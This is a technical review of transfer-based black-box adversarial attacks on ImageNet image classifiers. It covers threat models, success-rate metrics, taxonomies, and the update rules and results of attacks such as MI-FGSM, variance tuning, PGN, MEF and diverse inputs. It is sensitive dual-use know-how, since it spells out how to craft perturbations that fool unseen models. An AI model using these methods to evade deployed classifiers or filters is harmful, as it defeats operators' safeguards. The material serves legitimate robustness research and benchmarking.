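# Transfer-based black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers: changes to the model, the input and the optimiser compared

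## What a transfer attack is and how its success is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the alteration on a network they hold, the surrogate, and submits the altered input to a network they cannot inspect, the target model. The attack works to the extent that the two networks make the same mistake. Most research on the subject uses image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

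### From a classifier to an attack

An ImageNet classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each of 1,000 categories, such as "ostrich" or "American coot". It labels the picture with the most probable category. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common size in this research, consists of 268,203 numbers. The loss, written J(f(x), y) for a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y, measures how wrong the output is. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that f assigns to y, so a confident correct answer has a loss near zero.

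Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would change if each pixel value rose or fell slightly. These 268,203 slopes form the gradient with respect to the input. Computing them all takes one forward and backward pass through the network, called a gradient evaluation.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that changes too small to notice can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Their argument starts from a single linear unit, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect therefore grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε. If n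 = 268,203, m = 0.001 and ε = 16/255 (about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1), the sum moves by about 17. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude they would typically move the sum by about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for small pixel changes to mislead them, because designers favour components that behave linearly and so are easy to train. In their ImageNet demonstration, shifting each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

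The attacker's problem is therefore a constrained maximisation:

maximise J(f(x′), y) subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x′ is the altered image and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues spends the whole budget in one step, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J). *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the iterative version, now usually called I-FGSM, on which most later methods build:

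x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α·sign(∇J(f(xₜ), y)) }

The sign function discards the size of each slope, so a pixel value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope. Clipping keeps each value within ε of its original.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the common settings of ε = 16/255 and ten steps of α = 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. A pixel value that starts at 100 out of 255 ends at 116 if its slope is positive at all ten steps, and at 106.4 if the slope is positive at seven steps and negative at three. Ten steps of 1.6 add up to exactly 16, so clipping to the budget has no effect with these settings. Clipping matters in longer runs, such as the 300 steps that Wang and colleagues allow for targeted attacks. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class and steps in the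 direction that lowers the loss for that class.

In a transfer attack, the f in these formulas is the surrogate, because the attacker cannot compute gradients on the target model. An attack can succeed much less often on the target than on the surrogate. When Wang and colleagues ran the iterative attack I-FGSM on ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), 99.6% of the images misled ResNet-50 itself, 36.5% misled another CNN, VGG-16, and 7.5% misled a vision transformer (ViT), the other main kind of ImageNet classifier. One-step FGSM did far worse on ResNet-50, at 49.2%, but better on VGG-16 and the ViT, at 54.6% and 11.9%. Many researchers attribute the weaker transfer of I-FGSM to overfitting. Hundreds of later methods were designed to keep its high success rate on the surrogate without losing transfer to other models.

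### The early experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported both adversarial examples and their transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained two small networks on one half and a third on the other. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbations that made it fail on every test image. These images caused error rates between about 5% and 26% in the other networks. They then enlarged the perturbations from a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 to 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Error rates rose to between 96% and 98% when the two networks had trained on the same half, and to between 22% and 50% when they had not. Random noise of the same strength caused error rates under 3%. Transfer did not require shared training data, but both shared data and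 larger perturbations increased it substantially.

Goodfellow and colleagues took transfer as support for their linear explanation of adversarial examples. If a network misclassifies altered images across a broad region, and networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, then a direction that causes errors in one network should often cause errors in another.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used transfer in a practical attack and showed that adversarial examples transfer between different types of model. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the MNIST images that they had crafted against a logistic regression. They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google by training a surrogate on the labels returned for 800 queries, and reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon's and 88.94% on Google's. That setting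 is easier than the one in this report, because the surrogate was trained on the target model's own labels.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied transfer attacks on ImageNet without the queries that earlier work had used to build a surrogate. They took 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly, perturbed them on one network at a time, and tested the results on the other four. Depending on the pair, the second network still labelled between 5% and 39% of the images correctly. The perturbations were large by current standards. Their root mean square was about 23 brightness steps, which a budget of 16/255 would not allow.

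When a targeted attack used a single network, however, other networks almost never assigned the image the chosen class. Liu and colleagues got a large share of targeted images to transfer only by attacking several networks at once. They doubted that the linear explanation holds at this scale, because they found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were roughly at right angles to one another. They also submitted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classification service whose model and training data they did not know and whose labels differed from ImageNet's. Both untargeted and targeted examples transferred.

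### What the attacker is assumed to know

The Clarifai test comes close to the strict form of the threat model (the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do), in which the attacker sends no queries to the target model before submitting the finished image. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker may query the target model, how much the model's answers reveal, how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data, and how much such data the attacker has. They call the no-query case the most challenging. It also appeals to attackers, because the operator of the target model has no series of suspicious queries to notice.

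The usual assumptions about data are much more generous. Most transfer research assumes what Suya and colleagues call complete overlap: the surrogate and the target model were trained on the same data, or on samples from the same distribution with the same labels. An attacker can meet this condition without having any training images. If someone downloads a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and uses it to attack another ImageNet network, the review classifies this as complete overlap because the downloaded weights were learned from the shared data. Commercial services, whose training data are proprietary, are closest to the opposite case of no overlap. Suya and colleagues found no transfer attack designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, although they suspect that this case is the most relevant in practice.

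*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) varied the share of classes and training images that surrogate and target had in common, using CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, two smaller collections. Attacks no longer behaved as usually expected once the two models diverged. Suya and colleagues cite that work as evidence that removing the overlap can cut success significantly. The split-MNIST experiment and the Clarifai test both show that transfer can survive without shared data, but assuming shared data and classes probably inflates success rates. A success rate between two ImageNet networks is therefore better read as a generous estimate of what the same attack would achieve against a service with private data and its own labels.

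### Success rate, target accuracy and the test images

Wang and colleagues define the success rate of an untargeted attack as

success rate = (adversarial images with f(x′) ≠ y) / (all adversarial images)

where f is now the target model. A higher value means a stronger attack. Some papers report target accuracy instead, the share of adversarial images that the target model still labels correctly, and there a lower value means a stronger attack. The two sum to 100%, so the 5% to 39% that Liu and colleagues measured corresponds to success rates of 61% to 95%. For a targeted attack, success means that the target model returns the chosen class, and an image that merely draws some other wrong label counts as a failure.

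There is less agreement on the denominator. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides only by the number of images that mislead the surrogate. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 images mislead the surrogate, that 300 of those also mislead the target model, and that 20 others mislead only the target model. The survey's measure gives 50% (300/600), while the formula above gives 32% (320/1,000). The choice hardly matters for I-FGSM, which misleads the surrogate nearly every time, but it can change the measured success rate of a one-step attack considerably.

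Images that the target model misclassifies before any attack also distort the success rate. If a classifier mislabels 5% of the unaltered images, an empty perturbation scores 5% under the formula. Liu and colleagues avoided this by keeping only images that all five networks classified correctly. Papernot and colleagues count changes in the prediction, which also gives an empty perturbation a score of zero.

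Many papers use the same test images, which come from a competition on adversarial attacks and defences held at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers gathered pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with existing ImageNet classifiers and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 images for development, which became the common test set, and kept 5,000 for the final scoring. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the paper behind the winning attacks, reports that the organisers specified perturbation sizes from 4 to 16 brightness steps, so the usual budget of ε = 16/255 is at the top of that range.

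*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, rejected the set because some pictures carry watermarks or look edited, because the uniform image size is unrealistic, and because attacks should not be credited with success on images the model already mislabels. Sample size is a smaller concern. With 1,000 images, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point lead on a single target model is doubtful but a twenty-point lead is not. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of black-box attacks, repeated evaluations on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and judged a set of that size diverse enough to reflect an attack's performance.

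### Three places to change the update

The I-FGSM step has a few parts that a researcher can replace. Writing them out gives

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α·sign( G[ ∇J(f(T(xₜ)), y) ] ) }

In the plain attack, T and G do nothing and f is an off-the-shelf surrogate. Input transformation methods add a T, such as randomly resizing the image before it enters the network. Methods that change the surrogate replace f with a retrained or otherwise modified network, or with several networks. Methods that change the optimiser add a G, the rule that turns gradients into an update. The best-known of these is momentum, which adds up gradients from earlier steps.

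Two other kinds of method fit this scheme less well. Feature-loss attacks replace J, which the plain attack computes from the final label probabilities, with a loss that pushes the activations at an intermediate layer of the surrogate away from those of the original image. Trained perturbation generators are separate networks that output a perturbation or a finished adversarial image directly, without a step-by-step search.

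Published reviews agree on these ingredients but group them into different numbers of classes. Zheng and colleagues use four. Suya and colleagues use five for transfer attacks, as does *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Gu and colleagues use six because they divide generators into two classes, and Wang and colleagues use six because they put attacks on several surrogates in a separate class.

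| Review | Optimiser | Input | Surrogate | Loss | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | optimisation | data | model | feature | none |
| Suya and colleagues | gradient stabilisation | input augmentation | surrogate refinement | better loss functions | generative models |
| Zhao and colleagues | gradient stabilisation | input augmentation | surrogate refinement | feature disruption | generative modelling |
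| Gu and colleagues | optimisation technique | data augmentation | model component | loss objective | unconditional; class-conditional |
| Wang and colleagues | gradient-based | input transformation | model-related; ensemble-based | advanced objective | generation-based |

Papers differ on how to categorise some attacks. Variance tuning, which samples gradients at random points near the current image, counts as an optimiser change for Wang and colleagues and for Zheng and colleagues, but as an input augmentation for Zhao and colleagues. Both classifications are defensible. The method corrects the current gradient by adding the difference between the average gradient nearby and the gradient at the image itself, and in Wang and colleagues' formula the sum is exactly the average gradient over noisy copies of the image. The translation-invariant attack also fits both categories. It aims for a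 perturbation that works on shifted copies of the image, but its usual implementation blurs the gradient instead of shifting the image. Zhao and colleagues classify each attack by the key contribution claimed in its original paper, which is a workable convention.

The distinction between changing the input and changing the surrogate is even less sharp. Transforming an image x with T and then applying f gives f(T(x)), which is also the output of a new network, f∘T, whose first layer is T. The gradient is the same either way, so I-FGSM with a fixed input transformation is plain I-FGSM on a different surrogate. If T is random, each draw gives another network.

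Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) built their method on this identity in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. They call T loss-preserving if J(f(T(x)), y) ≈ J(f(x), y), and call deriving f∘T from f "model augmentation", a substitute for training more surrogates that takes little computation. Their transformation multiplies all pixel values by a factor of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or 1/16. On four networks, the average loss stayed nearly flat for factors between 0.1 and 1.3, which justifies treating f∘T as a working classifier for every factor except 1/16, which lies below the range they tested. They therefore recognise only two ways to improve transfer, a better optimiser and more models, and place their input transformation in the second.

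In *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the term "model augmentation" but argued that the networks obtained by earlier transformations are too similar to one another. They therefore add noise to the image and randomly rescale its frequency components, and they support this method by comparing the resulting gradients with those of other real networks. Their argument is about surrogates, although the attacker's code changes the input.

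The families also differ in when they require computation. In the pipeline of Zheng and colleagues, the attacker modifies the surrogate before the attack loop begins, and the strongest such methods in their benchmark need extra training. Transformations and optimisers act inside the loop, so their computation is repeated for every image. It multiplies when a method averages the gradients of several copies of the input at each step.

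## Method papers on optimisers

Most attacks first appear in a method paper, which proposes the attack and tests it. The researchers compute adversarial images on a surrogate with the new attack and several older ones, then compare success rates on a handful of target models. They choose and run the baselines themselves, and they choose the new attack's settings. In *Adversarial Example Soups*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 30 studies of transfer and found that all of them tuned settings by trying a range of values. Such an experiment can show that the new attack beat the chosen baselines, but it cannot rule out that a stronger baseline was missing or that the new attack won only because it computed more gradients for each image. Optimisers use from 10 to more than 3,000 gradient evaluations per image.

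### Momentum

I-FGSM uses each gradient once and then discards it. MI-FGSM (momentum iterative FGSM, or MI) keeps a running total. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* defines the update as

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁)

where J(x) is short for the surrogate's loss on image x, and g starts at zero. The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the magnitudes of all the slopes. Gradients vary in size from step to step, and dividing by the norm keeps one large gradient from swamping the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total survives. With μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM again, and with μ = 1 every gradient so far counts equally.

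For example, suppose one pixel value has normalised gradients of +0.3, −0.2 and −0.05 over three steps (far larger than real ones, for legibility). I-FGSM moves the value up, down and down, so if each step changes it by 1.6 brightness levels, it ends 1.6 levels below where it started. With μ = 1, MI's running totals are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. These are all positive, so MI moves the value up each time, and it ends 4.8 levels above its start. With μ = 0.5, the totals would be 0.3, −0.05 and −0.075, and MI would make the same moves as I-FGSM. Both methods need one gradient evaluation per step.

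The original experiment used four CNNs as surrogates: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. It compared MI with FGSM and I-FGSM at a perturbation budget of 16/255, with ten steps for the iterative attacks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the target, FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of images, I-FGSM on 22.8% and MI on 48.8%. Across all twelve pairs of different networks among the four, the averages were 28.6%, 24.2% and 52.4%. MI roughly doubled the transfer rate of I-FGSM without extra computation. Against three target models that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist attacked images, MI succeeded on only 8% to 26% of images.

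The paper's main explanation is that momentum stabilises the direction of the attack. Successive updates pointed in more similar directions under MI than under I-FGSM. By this account, a steadier path is less likely to end in a small region of high loss found only in the surrogate. Consistent with this, I-FGSM's transfer gradually fell as the number of steps increased from one to ten, while MI's stayed high.

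The paper's second explanation is that pixel values oscillate less under MI, so the perturbation is larger overall for the same ε. Larger perturbations may transfer better, so part of the gain may come from using more of the change that ε allows.

When the decay factor μ ranged from 0 to 2, success on the undefended target models peaked at about μ = 1.0. The exact value hardly matters near the peak. When Yang and colleagues varied μ from 0.91 to 1.00, success on one adversarially trained Inception-v3 ranged from 21.4% to 23.8%, only slightly wider than the range of 21.6% to 23.6% across ten repeated runs at μ = 1.00. In the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, MI still beat I-FGSM on every target model, but most newer optimisers beat MI.

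### Looking ahead

The accumulated momentum gives a rough forecast of where the image will go next. NI-FGSM (NI), which Lin and colleagues introduced alongside their pixel-scaling transformation, evaluates the gradient at that forecast position:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + α·μ·gₜ

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇J(x̃ₜ) / ‖∇J(x̃ₜ)‖₁

The step still starts from xₜ. If the loss begins to fall slightly beyond xₜ, the gradient at x̃ₜ points back, and the attack can change direction a step earlier than MI would. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) identifies MI with heavy-ball momentum and NI with Nesterov's accelerated gradient, both classical ways of speeding up optimisation.

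Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether the accumulated momentum is the best direction for looking ahead. Their method, pre-gradient guided momentum iterative FGSM (pre-gradient PI), looks ahead using only the gradient from the previous step. After the first two steps in the example above, the pixel's accumulated momentum is +0.1 but its latest gradient is −0.2, so NI looks ahead to a higher pixel value and pre-gradient PI to a lower one. Each then computes the gradient at its look-ahead point and, like MI, adds it to the accumulated momentum.

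NI and pre-gradient PI both need one gradient evaluation per step, as MI does, so the three are compared at equal compute, which is unusual in this literature. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps, MI succeeded on 44.5% of images on Inception-v4, NI on 51.9% and pre-gradient PI on 60.2%. On an adversarially trained Inception-v3 the three were nearly level, with MI and NI at 13.4% and pre-gradient PI at 14.9%.

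The scale of the normalised gradient matters when implementing NI. Dividing the gradient by the sum of its 268,203 magnitudes leaves entries of about four millionths, so NI's look-ahead would shift a typical pixel value by less than a hundred-thousandth of a brightness step, and NI would behave exactly like MI. NI scored seven points higher, so the implementation presumably divides by the average magnitude instead. The choice doesn't affect MI, because the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which doesn't change the signs that MI uses.

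The abbreviation PI-FGSM also stands for the patch-wise iterative attack, which has no look-ahead and no momentum. Patch-wise PI takes steps larger than ε/T and passes on whatever a pixel value cannot absorb to the pixels around it. In the formulation of Wang and colleagues, aₜ is the running total of a pixel value's moves before clipping, and each step computes

c = aₜ + β·(ε/T)·sign(∇J(xₜ))

C = max(|c| − ε, 0)·sign(c)

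xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + β·(ε/T)·sign(∇J(xₜ)) + γ·sign(W∗C) }

The factor β enlarges the step, and C is the overflow, the part of the total change that exceeds the budget ε. W is a small grid of weights that spreads the overflow over neighbouring pixels, and each neighbour then moves by γ in the resulting direction. With β = 5, ε = 16 and T = 10, for instance, each step changes a pixel value by 8 brightness levels. After three upward steps the total is 24, which exceeds the budget by 8, and that 8 is the overflow. The perturbation grows in patches, and each step needs one gradient evaluation. The row labelled PI-FGSM in the 2026 review is this attack, so its score is not evidence about pre-gradient PI.

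### Averaging over neighbouring images

The attacks described so far compute one gradient per step. Wang, Lin and colleagues average several in their enhanced momentum method, EMI-FGSM (EMI). At each step, EMI computes gradients at 11 points along the direction of the previous average gradient, on both sides of the current image, and adds their mean to the momentum. In the same experiment, EMI had a success rate of 72.7% on Inception-v4, compared with 60.2% for pre-gradient PI.

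Variance tuning (VT) samples in all directions. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, start from the observation that MI and NI only ever use gradients along the attack's own path. They add a correction v:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + (∇J(xₜ) + vₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ) + vₜ‖₁

vₜ₊₁ = (1/N)·Σᵢ ∇J(xₜ + rᵢ) − ∇J(xₜ)

Each rᵢ is random noise of up to β·ε per pixel value. Wang and He call v the gradient variance, but it is the average gradient around an image minus the gradient at the image, not a statistical variance. The original algorithm takes this correction from the previous step. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value was +0.25 at the previous image and averaged −0.1 around it, which gives a correction of −0.35. If the gradient at the current image is +0.2, the tuned value is −0.15, and an attack without momentum would move the pixel value down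 instead of up. When the gradient at the image changes little between steps, the two single-image terms nearly cancel, leaving the average over the noisy neighbours.

VT therefore comes close to running the attack on noisy copies of the image, which is why reviews disagree about which family it belongs to. The noise is strong, since Wang and He set β = 1.5, and with a budget of 16 brightness steps a neighbour may differ from the current image by as much as 24. They use N = 20 neighbours, so each iteration needs 21 gradient evaluations, including the one at the image itself.

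The VT experiment used Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101 as surrogates. The targets were the same four networks and three adversarially trained ones. The budget was again 16 with ten steps, and the baselines were MI and NI. Adding VT to MI raised the success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% when examples made on Inception-v3 were tested on Inception-v4. The average rose from 48.7% to 70.3% over all pairs of different undefended networks, and from 14.8% to 35.0% on the adversarially trained targets.

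Gains of 20 points are far too large to be noise, but VT computed 21 times as many gradients as MI, and no baseline in that comparison computed as many as VT. Wang and He also chose N and β using success rates on the same six target models for which they report results, which an attacker without queries could not measure. This choice probably had a minor effect, since even β = 1/5 improved transfer markedly and using more than 20 neighbours added little. Later tests confirm that VT beats MI. In the 2026 review, VT also beat several optimisers from later papers, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the baselines in those papers were weak.

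The gradient relevance attack (GRA) also corrects the current gradient with the average gradient of sampled neighbours. It adds a decay indicator, which penalises pixel values whose sign flips between steps. This reduces the effect of the flips directly, whereas momentum reduces the flips themselves by carrying over past gradients. With m neighbours, each step takes m + 1 gradient evaluations. In the 2026 review, GRA did considerably better than VT.

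### Searching for flat maxima

Averaging gradients over neighbours can also be interpreted as a search for a flat maximum, where the loss stays high when the image moves slightly. The average gradient around an image is the gradient of the average loss around it, so following it leads towards an image whose whole neighbourhood has high loss. The idea comes from research on training, where networks at flat minima of the training loss often do better on new data. In this analogy, the adversarial image corresponds to the network being trained, and the target model corresponds to the new data.

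Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) guards against the worst neighbour instead of considering the average one. Its objective is

maximise over x′: min J(x′ + n), with |nᵢ| ≤ εₙ for every pixel value i

At each step, an inner loop searches for the small shift n to the adversarial image x′ that lowers the surrogate's loss the most. The outer step then uses the gradient at x′ + n to update x′ so that the loss stays high even after this shift. The value of this objective is low at sharp peaks, because a small shift is enough to lower the loss there.

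In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran RAP for 400 outer steps, adding a ten-step inner search to each outer step after the first 100. An outer step with the search needs 11 gradient evaluations, so RAP needs about 3,400 per image, compared with ten for MI.

Ge and colleagues proposed penalising gradient norm (PGN) as a cheaper way to find flat maxima. On flat ground the gradient is small, so they subtract a penalty for the largest gradient near the image:

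maximise over x′: J(x′) − λ·max ‖∇J(z)‖₂, with z near x′

Computing that inner maximum exactly is infeasible, so PGN draws a random neighbour z and uses the loss and gradient at z in place of both terms. The attack still needs the gradient of the objective, but the gradient of a gradient norm involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which has about 72 billion entries for an image of 299 by 299 pixels.

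PGN needs only the product of the Hessian H with one direction, the direction of steepest descent v = −∇J(z)/‖∇J(z)‖₂. It estimates the product from two ordinary gradients, a technique called finite differences:

H·v ≈ [∇J(z + α·v) − ∇J(z)] / α

The gradient of J(z) − λ·‖∇J(z)‖₂ is ∇J(z) + λ·H·v. Substituting the estimate and writing δ for λ/α gives

(1 − δ)·∇J(z) + δ·∇J(z + α·v)

For each of many random neighbours, PGN takes a weighted average of the gradient there and the gradient one short step away, in the direction of lower loss. It then averages the results over all the neighbours and adds that to MI's momentum. With the default of 20 neighbours, this needs 40 gradient evaluations per attack step. RAP instead takes ten steps to find one neighbour with low loss.

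Ge and colleagues checked the approximation by adding the penalty to I-FGSM on Inception-v3, with a single neighbour per step. Without the penalty, 27.8% of images misled Inception-v4, and 1,000 images took 52 seconds. With exact second derivatives, success rose to 39.2%, but the run took 470 seconds and used nearly five times the memory. Finite differences achieved 37.9% in 96 seconds with no extra memory. The random neighbours may account for some of the improvement, but the penalty appears to contribute too, because success in the full attack rose with δ and peaked at 0.5, where the two gradients have equal weight.

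The main experiment used the 1,000 competition images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps for PGN. The surrogates were Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101, and the targets were the same four networks and three adversarially trained ones. When images crafted on Inception-v3 were tested on Inception-v4, MI succeeded on 51.0% of them, VT on 74.8%, RAP on 84.5% and PGN on 90.6%. Across all pairs of different undefended networks, the averages were 49.3%, 71.1%, 79.7% and 86.6%, in the same order. PGN beat RAP with about an eighth of the computation. Its lead over VT is harder to interpret because PGN used nearly twice as many gradient evaluations.

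Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, sorted the flat-maximum attacks by whether they use the loss or its gradient, and whether they consider the worst neighbour or the average one. They then ran two worst-neighbour attacks, RAP and PGN, and two average-neighbour attacks for 100 steps on 100 images. Once success had levelled off, the cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 means the same direction) was 0.10 to 0.25 in the worst-neighbour attacks and 0.38 to 0.88 in the average-neighbour attacks. Qiu and colleagues conclude that worst-neighbour attacks keep jumping between sharp spots, while average-neighbour attacks settle too early on a mediocre plateau. The measurements show the difference in steadiness, but the claim that either behaviour limits transfer is an interpretation. It also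 fits poorly with the original case for momentum, in which steadier updates were the advantage.

Their attack, maximin expected flatness (MEF), combines the two types. It looks for the worst small region near the image, and judges each region by its average loss:

maximise over x′: min over u of E[ J(x′ + u + r) ]

Here u is a shift to a nearby region, r is random noise within that region, and E is the average over r. A region of consistently low loss affects this average much more than a single sharp dip does. Finding the worst region would normally need an inner loop like RAP's, but MEF instead reuses gradients from earlier steps to estimate which way the loss falls. In the first version of the paper, which presented the attack as neighbourhood conditional sampling, the shift could reach 32 brightness steps and the noise 2.4, for a budget of 16. With 20 sampled points, each step needed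 about 20 gradient evaluations, half as many as PGN.

The earlier version of the MEF paper used Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 as surrogates and tested on seven undefended CNNs, with VT, EMI, RAP and PGN among the baselines. PGN's scores nearly match those reported by Ge and colleagues, which suggests the same budget of 16/255. MEF averaged 91.4% on networks other than the surrogate, against 88.7% for PGN. In the later version, with 22 models, MEF's reported lead over PGN is 4% with half the computation and 8% with equal computation. The 8% figure is more informative because extra computation cannot explain it. The 2026 review also ranks MEF first among optimisers and PGN second.

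The method papers agree less about the baselines. All of them ran attacks from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, and their success rates in per cent were as follows:

| Method paper | MI | NI | VT | EMI | RAP | PGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* | 48.8 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Wang and He | 43.6 | 51.7 | 71.7 | – | – | – |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | 44.5 | 51.9 | – | 72.7 | – | – |
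| Ge and colleagues | 51.0 | 61.4 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 84.5 | 90.6 |
| Qiu and colleagues, first version | – | – | 75.2 | 82.5 | 74.2 | 90.6 |
| Gradient evaluations per image | 10 | 10 | 210 | 110 | 3,400 | 400 |

MI's results vary by more than seven points across the papers, and NI's by nearly ten. Some of this variation comes from the test images, which the first three papers took from ImageNet's validation set and Ge and colleagues took from the competition set. A gain is therefore meaningful only when the baseline and the new attack come from the same paper.

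The results for RAP conflict seriously. It comes well ahead of VT in one paper and slightly behind it in another. The gap between papers is wider on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, where Ge and colleagues report 56.9% for RAP and Qiu and colleagues report 16.3%. The choice of test images could not plausibly account for 40 points, so the implementations or settings must have differed. The table by Qiu and colleagues also seems to contain a copying error, because RAP and PGN have identical scores and standard deviations on two target models when ResNet-101 is the surrogate. The 2026 review supports a lower estimate of RAP, where it is about level with VT.

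Xiaosen Wang co-wrote that review and the papers behind VT, EMI and PGN, and Zhijin Ge co-wrote the review and the PGN paper, so the review is not independent of those three attacks. Its assessment of MEF carries more weight because MEF came from a different group and outscored Wang and Ge's own attacks.

Papers from 2025 accept the goal of finding flat maxima but criticise the earlier attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that these attacks still end in regions that seem flat but are sharp. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) criticises RAP and PGN for controlling only the gradient, and proposes an objective that also includes the curvature of the loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation* (2025) argues that sampling neighbours improves transfer but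 weakens the attack. On the surrogate, at least, the loss in success is small. In the 2026 review, PGN misled ResNet-50, the surrogate, with 98.7% of its images, compared with 99.9% for MI.

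## Method papers on input transformations

VT, PGN and MEF compute gradients at slightly noisy versions of the current image. Input-transformation methods change the pixel values much more but keep the picture recognisable. They resize the image, dim it, mix it with another photograph or cut it into blocks before computing the gradient. The reasoning is that a perturbation fitted to one surrogate network may depend on exactly how its pixels line up, and so stop working when the image is shifted or resized. A perturbation that has to work on many altered versions should depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities.

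Gu and colleagues write the objective that these attacks share as

maximise over δ: E_T[ J(f(T(x + δ)), y) ] subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where T is a random transformation and E_T is the average over its draws. The attacker submits x + δ itself, so only the untransformed image has to respect the budget, and T can be drastic. The attack estimates the gradient of this average from N draws, with x′ as the current adversarial image:

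g = (1/N)·Σₖ ∇J(f(Tₖ(x′)), y)

The backward pass runs through T as well as the network, so T must be differentiable. If T moves the image three pixels to the right, the backward pass moves the gradient three pixels to the left, so that each entry corresponds to a pixel of the original image. The optimiser handles g like any other gradient, and most of the papers below use MI.

N is the number of input copies. With ten steps, an attack needs ten gradient evaluations per image if it uses one copy, the same as MI, and 200 if it uses 20.

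### Resizing and shifting

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced the first of these attacks, the diverse inputs method (DI or DIM), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. They took the idea from data augmentation, in which networks are trained on randomly altered images to prevent overfitting. They also knew from earlier work that simple transformations can make adversarial images ineffective, which suggested that transformed images would be useful hard cases for the attack.

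At each step, with probability p, DI resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width from 299 to 329 pixels and places it at a random position in a 330 by 330 pixel frame, filling the rest with zeros. Otherwise the image enters the network unchanged. DI uses only one copy of the image per step, so it averages gradients only across steps, through momentum.

Xie and colleagues tested DI on 5,000 photographs that all their networks classified correctly, with a budget of 15 brightness steps and p = 0.5. The surrogates were Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. Across the twelve pairs of different surrogate and target networks, average success rates were 15.6% for I-FGSM, 36.9% for DI without momentum, 41.4% for MI and 65.3% for DI with momentum. On three adversarially trained targets, adding DI to MI raised the average from 10.7% to 18.5%. Later attacks score far higher,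 but this comparison was unusually well controlled because all four attacks computed the same number of gradients. Larger values of p increased transfer but reduced success on the surrogate. Resizing with padding produced better transfer than any other transformation they tried, such as rotation or flipping.

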